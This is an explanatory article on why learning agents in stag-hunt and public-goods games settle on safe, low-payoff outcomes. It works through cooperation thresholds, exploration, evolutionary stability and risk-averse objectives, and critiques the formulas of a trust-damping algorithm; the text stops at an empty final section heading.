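# Risk aversion and information asymmetry as obstacles to cooperation among learning agents

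## The games, the learners and the two obstacles

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error while interacting with one another. They often settle on a safe outcome that leaves all of them worse off than cooperation would. Their chances of doing better depend partly on risk aversion, where an agent's learning rule penalises uncertain rewards, and information asymmetry, where some agents know things that others do not. Both effects appear in games small enough to solve by hand.

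The standard example is the stag hunt. Rousseau remarked that a man posted on a deer hunt would leave his place without scruple if a hare came within reach. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, put numbers on the story: hunting stag together pays each hunter 4, hunting stag alone pays 0, and going after hare pays 3 whatever the other hunter does. Papers on learning agents often call the safe action foraging. With that change of name, this is the running game:

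| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts | 4 | 0 |
| Agent forages | 3 | 3 |

If both agents hunt, one that switches to foraging drops from 4 to 3, so neither has a reason to switch. The same is true if both forage, because an agent that goes hunting by itself drops from 3 to 0. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The running game has two that matter, joint hunting and joint foraging, and an unstable third in which both agents randomise. Only joint hunting is the socially desirable outcome, the one with the highest total payoff. It yields 8, against 6 when both forage and 3 when they fail to match. Two agents at the foraging equilibrium would both prefer the hunting one, but neither can bring it about by switching alone.

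### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, or into probabilities over actions. In the running example, a policy is a single number, the probability of hunting.

The simplest way to put several learners together is to let each ignore the fact that the others are learning. *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026) describes this approach as independent learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of its environment and improves its own return with ordinary single-agent methods. If a partner hunts 60% of the time, an independent learner treats this as a chance event with a fixed 60% probability. But the partner is learning too, so the probability can change. The survey *Reinforcement Learning*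 (2024) points out that an agent's surroundings keep shifting as the other agents' policies change, even if the physical environment stays the same. An agent could try to learn the others' policies instead, but that is a harder problem.

*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) notes that if all the agents learn independently and settle on fixed actions, they have reached a Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium may not be cooperative, since joint foraging and joint hunting are both Nash equilibria.

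Most tasks of practical interest take more than one move. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) describes a Markov game as running over a series of steps. At each step, every agent observes the state of the environment, acts, and receives a reward that depends on the state and on everyone's actions. The joint action also affects the next state. A stag hunt on a grid, where the hunters must first walk to the stag, is a Markov game. The running game is the special case with only one state.

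### The cooperation threshold

Suppose an agent believes its partner will hunt with probability p. Hunting then pays 4p on average and foraging pays 3, so hunting is better when p is above three quarters. This value is the cooperation threshold, the probability of the partner cooperating above which the agent prefers to cooperate.

The same reasoning covers any two-action stag hunt. Let h be the payoff from hunting together, g the payoff from hunting alone, c the payoff from foraging while the partner hunts, and m the payoff when both forage. Peysakhovich and Lerer define a generalized stag hunt by the condition h > c ≥ m > g. Hunting pays ph + (1 − p)g on average, and foraging pays pc + (1 − p)m. Hunting is at least as good when

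p(h − c) ≥ (1 − p)(m − g).

On the left is the gain from joining a partner who hunts, weighted by the chance that the partner does. On the right is the loss from hunting alone, weighted by the chance of that. Solving for p gives

cooperation threshold = (m − g) / [(h − c) + (m − g)].

In the running game this is 3 / (1 + 3) = 0.75. When the foraging payoff doesn't depend on what the partner does, the formula simplifies to the one in *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026): (foraging payoff − lone-hunting payoff) / (joint-hunting payoff − lone-hunting payoff).

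The threshold can be high even when cooperation yields a large payoff, because it depends just as much on the payoff from hunting alone, which no agent receives at either equilibrium. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) uses stag hunts in which joint hunting yields 2, foraging yields 1, and hunting alone yields −2, −6 or −10. The formula gives thresholds of 0.75, 0.875 and about 0.92. Each equilibrium has the same payoff in all three games, but in the last one an agent needs to be more than 90% sure that its partner will hunt before hunting makes sense.

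### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named two ways one equilibrium can dominate another. The payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player the highest payoff, which in the running example is joint hunting. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action has the higher expected payoff for an agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to choose either action. For that agent, hunting has an expected payoff of 2 and foraging has 3, so joint foraging is risk-dominant.

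The formal test compares what an agent would lose by leaving each equilibrium alone. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, state it for two agents by multiplying their losses: the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. Leaving joint hunting costs an agent 1 and leaving joint foraging costs it 3, so the products are 1 and 9. When both agents face the same payoffs, the test comes down to whether the cooperation threshold is above one half. If it is, foraging is risk-dominant. (A footnote in Peysakhovich and Lerer has this the wrong way round, though their main argument does not depend on it.)

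In a game with identical payoffs for both agents, the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin of attraction, which means that learning ends there from a larger set of starting policies or beliefs. If both agents start out more than 75% confident that the other will hunt, both hunt, each sees the other hunt, and their confidence grows. If both start below 75%, neither hunts and their confidence falls.

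The same equilibrium can be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. In the running game, cutting the foraging payoff from 3 to 1 lowers the threshold to 0.25, which makes joint hunting dominant in both senses. The game is still a stag hunt, but coordinating on joint hunting is much easier.

### Two games with a different problem

The prisoner's dilemma resembles the stag hunt, but defecting is always the better choice. In the version that Skyrms uses, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 and mutual defection gives each 2, while an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever the partner does, so no degree of trust favors cooperation and there is no cooperation threshold. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) distinguishes the games by motive. Agents in a stag hunt defect out of fear that the partner will not cooperate,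 whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they have both fear and greed. In the notation above, fear is m − g and greed is c − h. The running game has fear of 3 and greed of −1.

Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms supposes that each round of his prisoner's dilemma has a 0.6 chance of being followed by another, and that players choose between always defecting and a "trigger" strategy, which cooperates until the other side defects. Two trigger players expect 7.5 each, and two defectors expect 5 each. When a trigger player meets a defector, the trigger player expects 4 and the defector expects 7. These payoffs form a stag hunt in which trigger is the better choice only if the other player's chance of choosing it is above two thirds. The prospect of future rounds makes cooperation an equilibrium, but the players still need enough trust to choose it.

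The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each of n agents holds some coins and either contributes them all to a common pot or keeps them. The pot grows by a multiplication factor f and everyone receives an equal share, contributors or not. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*, use this payoff:

payoff to agent i = (f / n) × (total coins contributed) + (coins agent i kept).

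A coin in the pot is worth f to the group but only f/n to the agent that put it there, and the three types of game follow from this. When f is at most 1 the game is competitive: contributing never raises the group's total, and every agent does best by keeping its coins. Between 1 and n the game is mixed, because the group gains from contributions and the individual contributor loses. From n upwards it is cooperative, and contributing is in each agent's own interest (at exactly n an agent is indifferent). Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, work out the payoffs for two agents with 4 coins each:

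| f | Both contribute | Agent contributes alone | Agent keeps, partner contributes | Both keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (competitive) | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 1.5 (mixed) | 6 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 3.5 (cooperative) | 14 | 7 | 11 | 4 |

The middle row is a prisoner's dilemma. In every row, the difference in payoff between contributing and keeping is the same whatever the partner does. At f = 1.5, for example, keeping is better by 1 whether the partner contributes or keeps. An agent that cares only about its average payoff therefore needs to know f, but doesn't need to predict what the others will do. This makes the linear public goods game a poor model of mistrust, but well suited to studying agents that are unsure what kind of game they are in.

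This depends on the game being linear. If the public good appears only once enough agents contribute, the game becomes a many-player stag hunt, and forecasts of the others' behaviour matter again.

### Risk aversion, and why risk dominance is something else

A risk-neutral agent maximises its average return, while a risk-averse agent maximises a measure that penalises variable returns or bad worst cases. In the running example, if an agent's partner hunts exactly 75% of the time, hunting yields 4 three times in four and otherwise nothing, an average of 3, while foraging always yields 3. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between the two but a risk-averse agent forages, so risk aversion tends to push the threshold in this game above 0.75.

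The risk-aversion level of an objective is how strongly it penalises risk, so a higher level means a more averse agent. Papers use incompatible conventions for it. Mohammadi and colleagues use a negative parameter for aversion, while Ganguly and colleagues use a positive one. Orzan and colleagues raise the shared part of the payoff to a power, with exponents below 1 for averse agents.

The kind of risk the agent dislikes also matters. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, separate randomness in the other agents' actions from randomness in the environment. They argue that the two are fundamentally different because the first changes as the other agents learn, while the second stays fixed. The game in the running example has only the first kind.

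Risk dominance is a property of a game, and the even-odds test for it uses plain averages, whereas risk aversion is an agent's attitude to risk. The two are easy to confuse because, in the running game, foraging is both risk-dominant and what a very cautious agent would choose. In the easier version, where foraging has a payoff of 1, joint hunting is risk-dominant, yet an agent that considers only the worst case still forages, since 1 is better than 0. Mohammadi and colleagues prove more generally that, with the payoffs held fixed, changing the agents' attitude to risk can change which equilibrium a population settles on in the long run. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* uses "risk" for the payoff from hunting alone, which is also a feature of the game.

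### Kinds of not knowing

Strategic uncertainty is uncertainty about what the other agents will do, and it persists even when everyone knows the payoffs. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty*, borrow an example from Lawrence Summers in which each of a borrower's creditors has $10 at stake. A creditor who stays earns $1 if the borrower remains solvent and loses the $10 if it does not, while a creditor who withdraws neither gains nor loses. If enough creditors withdraw, the borrower fails. Everyone knows this, and all would be better off if everyone stayed, but a creditor needs to be about 91% confident that enough others will stay before staying is worth it. Laboratory experiments can isolate this uncertainty. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, discusses a series by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil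 in which people played coordination games repeatedly, uncertain only about one another's choices.

Uncertainty about the world is a separate matter. *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning* (Barfuss and Mann, 2021) distinguishes two kinds: an agent may not know what will happen next, or it may not know the current state. Suppose neither hunter can tell whether there is a stag in the forest, and both put the chance at 90%. Joint hunting is then worth 3.6 on average, and the threshold rises to about 0.83. Because both agents share this uncertainty equally, it has the same effect as slightly lowering the payoff for joint hunting.

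*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines information asymmetry as a situation in which interacting agents have different levels of information relevant to a joint action. It gives the example of a used car whose seller knows its condition better than the buyer does. The buyer cannot rely on what the seller says, so a good car may go unsold. In the stag hunt, information is asymmetric when only one hunter has found fresh tracks. That hunter knows the stag is there but doesn't know whether a partner who has seen no tracks will turn up.

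Many experiments blur these categories. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan and colleagues give each agent its own reading of f. The readings are all equally noisy, and the noise is large (a standard deviation of 2, for values of f between 0.5 and 3.5). Two agents in the same game with a true f of 1.5 could easily read 0.5 and 3, so that one sees a competitive game and the other a cooperative one. The uncertainty is shared in the sense that neither agent is better informed, but they hold different private information. In a linear public goods game this disagreement should do little harm, because a risk-neutral agent's best choice depends only on its own estimate of f. In a stag hunt it could be enough to keep both agents from hunting the stag, since each would have to guess what the other had seen.

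## Why learners without risk aversion still drift to the safe outcome

Agents that care only about their average payoff still often end up foraging. In the running example, hunting is worthwhile only for an agent that is at least 75% sure its partner will hunt too, and ordinary trial-and-error learning often doesn't make agents that confident. A risk-averse learner should therefore be compared with a risk-neutral one that already fails to cooperate much of the time.

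### Two runs of the running game

Peysakhovich and Lerer explain the drift with a simple learner. Each agent holds a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt. In each round, it chooses the action with the higher expected payoff given that belief, observes what its partner does, and shifts its belief in that direction. They don't specify how far the belief shifts. One easy choice is to have the agent count, starting as if it had already watched its partner for ten rounds and adding each new round to the tally. If the partner hunted in eight of those ten imagined rounds, the agent's starting belief is 0.8.

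At 0.8, hunting is worth 3.2 on average, against 3 for foraging, so both agents hunt and both beliefs rise to 9/11. At 0.7, hunting is worth only 2.8, so both agents forage and both beliefs fall to 7/11. The gap then widens every round:

| Rounds played | Belief of a pair starting at 0.8 | Belief of a pair starting at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
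| 5 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

The second pair never has a bad experience with hunting because neither agent ever tries it. Each agent's caution gives the other more reason to be cautious.

If one agent starts above the threshold and the other below, the outcome depends on how they update. Suppose the first starts at 0.8 and the second at 0.7. The first hunts alone, gets nothing, and drops to 8/11, or about 0.73. The second sees that hunt and rises to the same figure. Both are now below the threshold, so they forage from then on. If the first agent instead has a longer memory, say 19 hunts in 20 rounds, it hunts alone for three rounds (counting an exact tie as foraging). By then its partner has reached 0.77 and joins in.

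Stubbornness of that kind can keep a pair from drifting to the safe outcome, but agents that weigh evidence equally rarely avoid it. If their starting beliefs are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, both start above 0.75 only one time in sixteen. Some pairs with only one agent above 0.75 also avoid the safe outcome, provided the doubtful agent's belief plus a third of the hopeful agent's exceeds 1. Including them brings the total to about one pair in twelve.

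### What exploration does

Learners also have to explore. A common method, epsilon-greedy, makes an agent ignore what it has learned with probability e and pick an action at random. Half of those random picks are hunts, so a partner that intends to hunt does so with probability 1 − e/2. In the running game, that probability falls below the cooperation threshold of 0.75 once e exceeds 0.5.

That exploration rate is high compared with the default of 0.1 that *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) uses for most of the methods it compares. At a rate of 0.1, the partner hunts 95% of the time and the expected payoff from hunting is 3.8, so a pair that already hunts has no reason to stop.

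In harsher games, less exploration is enough to make cooperation fail. With a cooperation threshold of t, cooperation fails once the exploration rate e exceeds 2(1 − t). In the stag hunt where hunting alone pays −10, the threshold is 11/12, so a rate of just over one sixth is enough. Adding partners also lowers the rate at which cooperation fails. If the hunt needs everyone and each agent explores at a rate of 0.1, an agent with six partners finds them all hunting only about 74% of the time. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) gives the probability that at least one of n agents explores as 1 − (1 − e)^n. With ten agents exploring at 0.1, at least one explores in 65% of rounds.

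All this assumes that an agent knows its partner's long-run habits, but learners react to recent events. Matignon and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which one agent tries something, the others adapt too quickly, as if its policy had changed, and their adapting causes further instability. Suppose an agent's belief that its partner will hunt moves a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever it has just seen, and the agent stops hunting when that belief falls below 0.75. Starting from complete trust, an agent whose belief moves 30% of the way drops to 0.7 after one stray forage and stops hunting. An agent whose belief moves 10% of the way stops after three forages in a row. Starting from complete distrust, the fast learner needs to see four hunts in a row before it hunts again, and the slow one needs fourteen. Recovering trust takes longer than losing it because 0.75 is much closer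 to full trust than to none.

Trained agents can be fragile in the same way. In experiments by Gonzales and colleagues, pairs that had learned to hunt stag lost much of their return when a partner's behaviour became noisy.

### Why hunting looks bad before it can succeed

Most reinforcement learners hold no explicit beliefs about their partners. They keep a running estimate of the reward from each action, called its action value, and mostly choose the action with the highest one. Early in training, both agents act mostly at random. They learn that hunting yields 2 on average and foraging yields 3, so they switch to foraging. After that, an exploratory hunt almost always meets a foraging partner and yields nothing, so the estimate for hunting falls from 2 towards 0. The original estimate was accurate for a random partner, but it underestimated the reward from hunting once both agents had learned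 to do it.

Wei and Luke call this problem relative overgeneralisation, a term they credit to Wiegand (2004). It occurs when agents prefer a worse equilibrium because their actions in it do better against arbitrary partners. They define it for games in which all agents receive the same reward, and give an example with three actions. Each agent gets 10 if both choose *a*, and 0 if only one does. Each gets 5 if both choose *b*, 7 if both choose *c*, and 6 if one chooses *b* and the other *c*. Against a partner choosing at random, *a* yields an average of 3.3, *b* 3.7 and *c* 4.3, so the agents tend to settle on *c* and get 7 instead of 10.

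Wei and Luke say that the problem needs at least three actions per agent, but this applies to games with a shared reward. The running game has only two actions, and its rewards are not shared. With two actions and a shared reward, a mismatch gives both agents the same payoff, and at least one of them will find that the better equilibrium's action has the higher average. In a stag hunt, a mismatch gives the hunter 0 and the forager 3, so both agents can find that foraging has the higher average.

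The effect can be severe. In the climbing game, a standard test with three actions per agent, the best joint action gives a reward of 11 and a near miss gives −30. Against a random partner, one agent's actions are worth −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7 on average, and the action needed for the best outcome is the one worth −6.3. Matignon and colleagues tested ordinary independent Q-learners, which learn action values of this kind. Even with a tuned exploration schedule, the learners found the best joint action in only 16% of trials. Tuning matters a great deal in another of their games, where agents receive −100 if they aim for different outcomes among two equally good ones. One schedule for reducing exploration succeeded in 96.6% of trials in that game, while a much faster one succeeded in none.

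More recent work shows the same problem. *QSIM* (2026) uses a version of the climbing game as a test and notes that many algorithms get stuck at safer outcomes. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a similar game in which a single controller that picks both agents' actions gets the best payoff immediately, while independent learners do not. Joint control does not always help in larger tasks, though. In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of predators chasing prey on a grid, choosing the best joint action helped on a 5×5 grid with faster prey but slowed the predators on an 8×8 one, perhaps because the team had tried too few of the possible joint actions.

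### Rare mistakes and the long run

The learners discussed so far settle into one equilibrium and mostly stay there. Evolutionary game theorists study where a population spends its time if its members never stop making occasional mistakes. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) proved that in symmetric two-action games with two strict equilibria, the population spends most of its time at the risk-dominant one. (An equilibrium is strict if any agent that deviates on its own does worse.) In the running game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is joint foraging.

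Suppose ten agents each play the running game against all the others. Every round, each agent chooses the best reply to what the others did last time, except that with a small probability it does the opposite. If everyone is hunting, three simultaneous mistakes are enough to switch the group to foraging, while switching back takes eight. With a mistake rate of 1%, three simultaneous mistakes happen about once in 9,000 rounds, and eight happen about once in 200 trillion. Theorists call an outcome stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive share of its time there as the mistake rate shrinks to zero. Here, only joint foraging is stochastically stable.

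However, the long run can be extremely long. With 100 agents and the same mistake rate, a hunting population would need 25 simultaneous mistakes to collapse, which would take roughly 10^27 rounds to occur. For a large population of this kind, the starting point predicts the observed outcome far better than the theorem does.

The theorem also depends on mistakes becoming rare at the same pace in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, object that if mistakes stand for experiments, agents should experiment less when they are doing well. Suppose the mistake rate is ε while the population is in the foraging basin and ε^a while it is in the hunting basin. Leaving joint hunting takes mistakes by about a quarter of a large population, and leaving joint foraging takes about three quarters, so joint hunting is the long-run outcome if a is greater than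 3. At an ε of 1%, hunters would have to make fewer than one mistake per million choices. Cutting their mistake rate by a constant factor, even a large one, would not change the long-run outcome as ε approaches zero.

Bergin and Lipman prove more generally that, with suitable mistake rates, long-run behaviour can come arbitrarily close to any long-run pattern that the mistake-free process allows. The result for foraging therefore depends on the assumption about mistakes. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025), for example, proves that if agents' exploration depends on their payoffs and they all use the same exploration rule, learning selects the equilibrium that is best for the worst-off player. In the running game, that equilibrium is joint hunting.

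### Slow learners that make mistakes

*Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026), a preprint from June, seems at first to contradict the evolutionary result. It simulates pairs of agents that know nothing about the payoffs and start out equally likely to choose stag or hare. In its main comparisons, hare always pays 1, joint stag pays 4 and lone stag pays 0. After each round, an agent raises the probability p of the action it has just taken:

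new p = p + α(1 − p) × (total earned from that action so far) / (4 × rounds played).

The learning rate α ranges from just above 0 to 1. In 1,000 runs per setting, pairs with α at 1 and no mistakes ended up hunting stag about half the time, compared with about 90% when both agents had α at 0.1. Fast learners also hunted stag more often if they sometimes did the opposite of what they had chosen, and error rates of 0.2 to 0.3 worked best. The benefit faded at higher error rates, and when both agents always did the opposite, the rate was again near 50%.

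Fast learning hurts cooperation because the first few rounds largely determine what the fastest learners end up doing. If both agents hunt in round one, which happens a quarter of the time, each one's probability of hunting jumps from 50% to 100% and they hunt forever. Otherwise, an agent that foraged is now 62.5% likely to forage again, while one that hunted alone has earned nothing and stays at 50%. Slower learners average over many more rounds before settling on one action.

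The preprint also describes an experiment with 45 pairs of people and the same four-to-one payoffs. Both players went for the stag in 56% of 5,186 rounds, and both went for the hare in 27%. These results only weakly support the model, because the players, unlike the simulated agents, could watch each other move.

Averaging helps in these simulations because the averages favour stag. The simulations use the payoffs from the easier version of the running game, which has a threshold of 0.25. Joint stag is therefore risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant, although the preprint calls hare the risk-dominant choice. The theorem of Kandori and colleagues also predicts stag in this game, so the two results are compatible.

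In the running game, slow learning would probably make joint hunting less likely. When both choices are equally likely, an agent hunts successfully a quarter of the time and forages half the time, so under the preprint's formula slow learners drift towards stag only if its payoff is more than twice that of hare. The game's payoffs of 4 for stag and 3 for hare fall well short of that. The fastest learners would still have a one-in-four chance of settling on joint hunting in the first round. Frequent errors wouldn't help either. At an error rate of 0.3, a partner that has chosen to hunt does so 70% of the time, which is well above a threshold of 0.25 but below one of 0.75.

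## How a risk-averse objective makes cooperation harder to reach

A risk-averse agent prefers a guaranteed payoff of 3 to a gamble that averages 3, so in the running game it will hunt only if its partner hunts more than 75% of the time. Any risk-averse objective raises the threshold for cooperation in any stag hunt where foraging has a fixed payoff, but if foraging is also risky, the threshold can fall instead. The size of the increase depends on how the objective measures risk, but common settings raise the threshold to 90% or higher.

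### Three ways to penalise risk

The simplest measure takes the average payoff and subtracts k standard deviations, where k is the risk-aversion level. If the partner hunts with probability p, a hunter gets 4 or 0. The average is 4p and the standard deviation is 4√(p(1 − p)), so hunting is worthwhile when

4p − 4k√(p(1 − p)) ≥ 3.

With k at 0.5, the threshold is 0.90. At that point the average is 3.6 and the standard deviation is 1.2, so subtracting half the standard deviation from the average leaves 3. With k at 1, the threshold is about 0.96. This measure is flawed because it can value a gamble below its worst outcome. With k at 0.5, hunting has a negative value if the partner hunts less than 20% of the time, even though a hunter never gets less than 0.

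Entropic risk, which Gonzales and colleagues use, avoids that flaw. It gives bad outcomes exponentially more weight than good ones:

value = −(1/τ) × log(average of e^(−τ × payoff)).

Here τ is the risk-aversion level. When τ is close to zero, the value is close to the ordinary average, and as τ grows it approaches the worst outcome. Setting the value of hunting equal to 3 gives

cooperation threshold = (1 − e^(−3τ)) / (1 − e^(−4τ)),

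which is about 0.90 at a level of 0.5 and 0.97 at a level of 1. The level only means something relative to the size of the payoffs. If every payoff in the running game were ten times larger, a level of 0.5 would act like a level of 5 and the threshold would be above 0.999999. Two experiments with the same τ can therefore involve very different amounts of caution.

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst fraction a of outcomes. A smaller a means a more risk-averse agent, and an a of 1 gives the ordinary average. If a is 0.2 and the partner forages at least 20% of the time, the worst fifth of hunts all fail and hunting is worth 0. If the partner forages less often, the worst fifth includes some successful hunts, which are worth 4 each. In general, when the partner hunts with probability p and the failure rate 1 − p is below a, hunting is worth 4(a − 1 + p)/a. This reaches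 3 when p is 1 − a/4, which is 0.95 for an a of 0.2.

The table gives the value of hunting with three different partners. Foraging is always worth 3.

| Objective | Threshold | Partner hunts 50% | Partner hunts 80% | Partner hunts 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 0.75 | 2.00 | 3.20 | 3.80 |
| Average minus 0.5 standard deviations | 0.90 | 1.00 | 2.40 | 3.36 |
| Entropic risk, level 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.13 | 2.35 | 3.45 |
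| Entropic risk, level 1 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 1.54 | 2.70 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |

A risk-neutral agent would hunt with a partner who hunts 80% of the time, but none of the other agents would. An agent with an entropic level of 1 would not hunt even with a partner who hunts 95% of the time.

Risk aversion makes joint hunting harder to reach and sustain, but joint hunting remains an equilibrium under all of these objectives. A partner who is certain to hunt poses no risk to penalise, so each threshold stays below 1 at any finite level of aversion.

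### What a higher threshold does to learning

With a threshold of 0.90, the earlier pair of learners with starting beliefs of 0.8 would no longer learn to hunt, because they would forage in the first round and lose confidence from then on. If starting beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, both agents start above the risk-neutral threshold one time in 16, above 0.90 one time in 100, and above 0.95 one time in 400.

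Risk aversion also lowers the exploration rate at which cooperation breaks down. Risk-neutral agents can tolerate a rate of up to 0.5, but the limit is about 0.2 for the agents with a threshold of 0.90, 0.1 for the CVaR agent and 0.06 for the agent with an entropic level of 1. At the common default of 0.1, the CVaR agent is therefore indifferent between hunting and foraging, and the agent with an entropic level of 1 forages, even if its partner always intends to hunt.

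The change is larger in a population. In the earlier group of ten risk-neutral agents, hunting collapsed only after three simultaneous mistakes, which happened about once in 9,000 rounds. With a threshold of 0.90, one mistake is enough if each agent treats its next partner as a random draw from the other nine. The agents that did not make the mistake see eight hunters out of nine, or 89%, and switch to foraging. At the same 1% mistake rate, at least one agent makes a mistake in about one round in ten.

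Early in training, when partners act at random, learners that estimate each action's value from experience already value hunting less than foraging. Risk aversion widens the gap, cutting the value of hunting from 2 to about 1 under the milder measures in the table and to 0 under CVaR. Under CVaR, the estimate also stays at 0 as the partner goes from never hunting to hunting 80% of the time, because the worst fifth of hunts still all fail. If both agents use this objective, neither has a reason to hunt more often until the other already hunts more than 80% of the time.

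Risk aversion can also make foraging more attractive in games where risk-neutral agents would favour hunting. In the easier version of the running game, where foraging pays 1, subtracting half a standard deviation raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.50, and an entropic level of 1 raises it to 0.64. Agents with that entropic level prefer to forage when their partner is equally likely to hunt or forage, even though joint hunting is risk-dominant by the ordinary test.

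These figures assume that the agent applies the penalty to each round separately. It could instead apply the penalty to its total over many rounds, and then the threshold depends heavily on the choice of risk measure. If the partner's choices are independent from round to round, the average total over 100 rounds is 100 times as large as for one round, but the standard deviation is only ten times as large. Subtracting half a standard deviation from the average total therefore lowers the threshold to 0.77. Under entropic risk the threshold doesn't change, because the value for a sum of independent rounds is the sum of their separate values. If the partner does the same thing in every round, playing more rounds doesn't average out the risk under any measure.

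### Damping the updates instead of the returns

Ganguly and colleagues present it as a paradox that using risk aversion to make an agent robust to an unreliable partner makes the agent less willing to cooperate. Their proposition uses entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), which is the lowest average payoff the agent could get if the partner's behaviour differed from what the agent expects by up to a set amount. To get a simple formula, they approximate EVaR as the average minus β standard deviations, which is the first measure above with β in place of k.

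The direction of the proposition is correct, since it follows from preferring a certain payoff to a gamble with the same average. The size of the effect is not. If t is the risk-neutral threshold and D is the difference between the payoffs for joint hunting and hunting alone, their formula is

new threshold = t + β√(t(1 − t)) / D.

The formula should not divide by D, because D multiplies both the average gain from hunting and its standard deviation, and so cancels out. With the division, the formula implies that paying the agents in cents instead of dollars would change how much they need to trust each other. In the running game with β at 0.5, the exact answer is 0.90, while the formula gives 0.80 with the division and 0.97 without it. The version without the division is a good approximation for small values of β but overshoots for larger ones.

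The approximation of EVaR also understates the effect. For normally distributed returns, EVaR with β at 0.5 subtracts about 1.18 standard deviations, while the approximation subtracts only 0.5. Calculating EVaR exactly for the running game gives a threshold of 0.993.

Ganguly and colleagues propose keeping the ordinary average as the objective and changing how the agent learns from it. Their policy-gradient learners compare each reward with a baseline, usually a recent average. A learner becomes more likely to repeat an action if the reward beats the baseline, and less likely otherwise. Noorani (2023) found in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Risk-Sensitivity* that risk-neutral agents using a basic form of this method settled on the low-payoff equilibrium of a repeated stag hunt. Ganguly and colleagues hope that an agent that reacts less to each failed hunt will not give up on a partner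 who is only exploring.

Their algorithm, RATTL, multiplies each update that follows a hunt by a trust factor:

trust factor = 1 / (1 + βq(1 − q)).

Here q is a running estimate of how often the partner hunts. The factor is close to 1 when the partner is predictable and smallest when q is 0.5. With β at 1, the factor never falls below 0.8, so the damping is mild. Updates after foraging are not damped. The algorithm can also adjust β, raising it when rewards fall.

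A theorem in the paper states that RATTL lowers the threshold by about βt(1 − t)/D. The proof begins from a correct condition, which is that hunting becomes more likely when

trust factor × (average payoff from hunting − baseline) > foraging payoff − baseline.

Solving this shows that the threshold drops by about βt(1 − t)/D multiplied by (baseline − foraging payoff). The theorem leaves out that last factor, which can be negative. In the running game with β at 1, if the agent has been hunting successfully and its baseline is 4, the missing factor is 1 and the threshold falls from 0.75 to about 0.70, as the theorem predicts. But if several failed hunts have brought the baseline down to 2, the threshold rises to about 0.79. If the baseline always equals the agent's current average reward, the threshold doesn't change.

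Damping can therefore protect existing cooperation, because the agent's baseline still reflects the good rounds. Ganguly and colleagues designed it for this purpose. But damping makes cooperation less likely for agents that have been hunting and failing, whereas under the theorem the threshold is lower in every case.

Their predictions for specific games contain arithmetic errors as well. The table compares the thresholds they print, for β at 1, with the results of their own formula:

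| Payoffs for joint hunting, foraging, hunting alone | Risk-neutral threshold | Printed RATTL threshold | Threshold from their formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, −5 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 4, 2, −1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Under their formula, the range of beliefs leading to cooperation, from the threshold up to 1, would grow by 7%, 12% and 11%. They report growth of 17%, 25% and 21%, but those percentages are how far the printed thresholds fall. They also label the second game Chicken, but its payoffs make it another stag hunt.

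Two more of the paper's results need correcting. It describes cooperation under risk-neutral learning as collapsing exponentially once partners explore, but its expression for the probability of hunting approaches the threshold from above without crossing it. Its formula for the best value of β comes from balancing a loss that should fall as β rises against one that grows. As printed, both losses grow, so the best β would be zero. The formula would follow if the first loss were proportional to e^(−βε) instead of 1 − e^(−βε), where ε measures how much the partner's behaviour varies.

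### What the stag hunt runs measured

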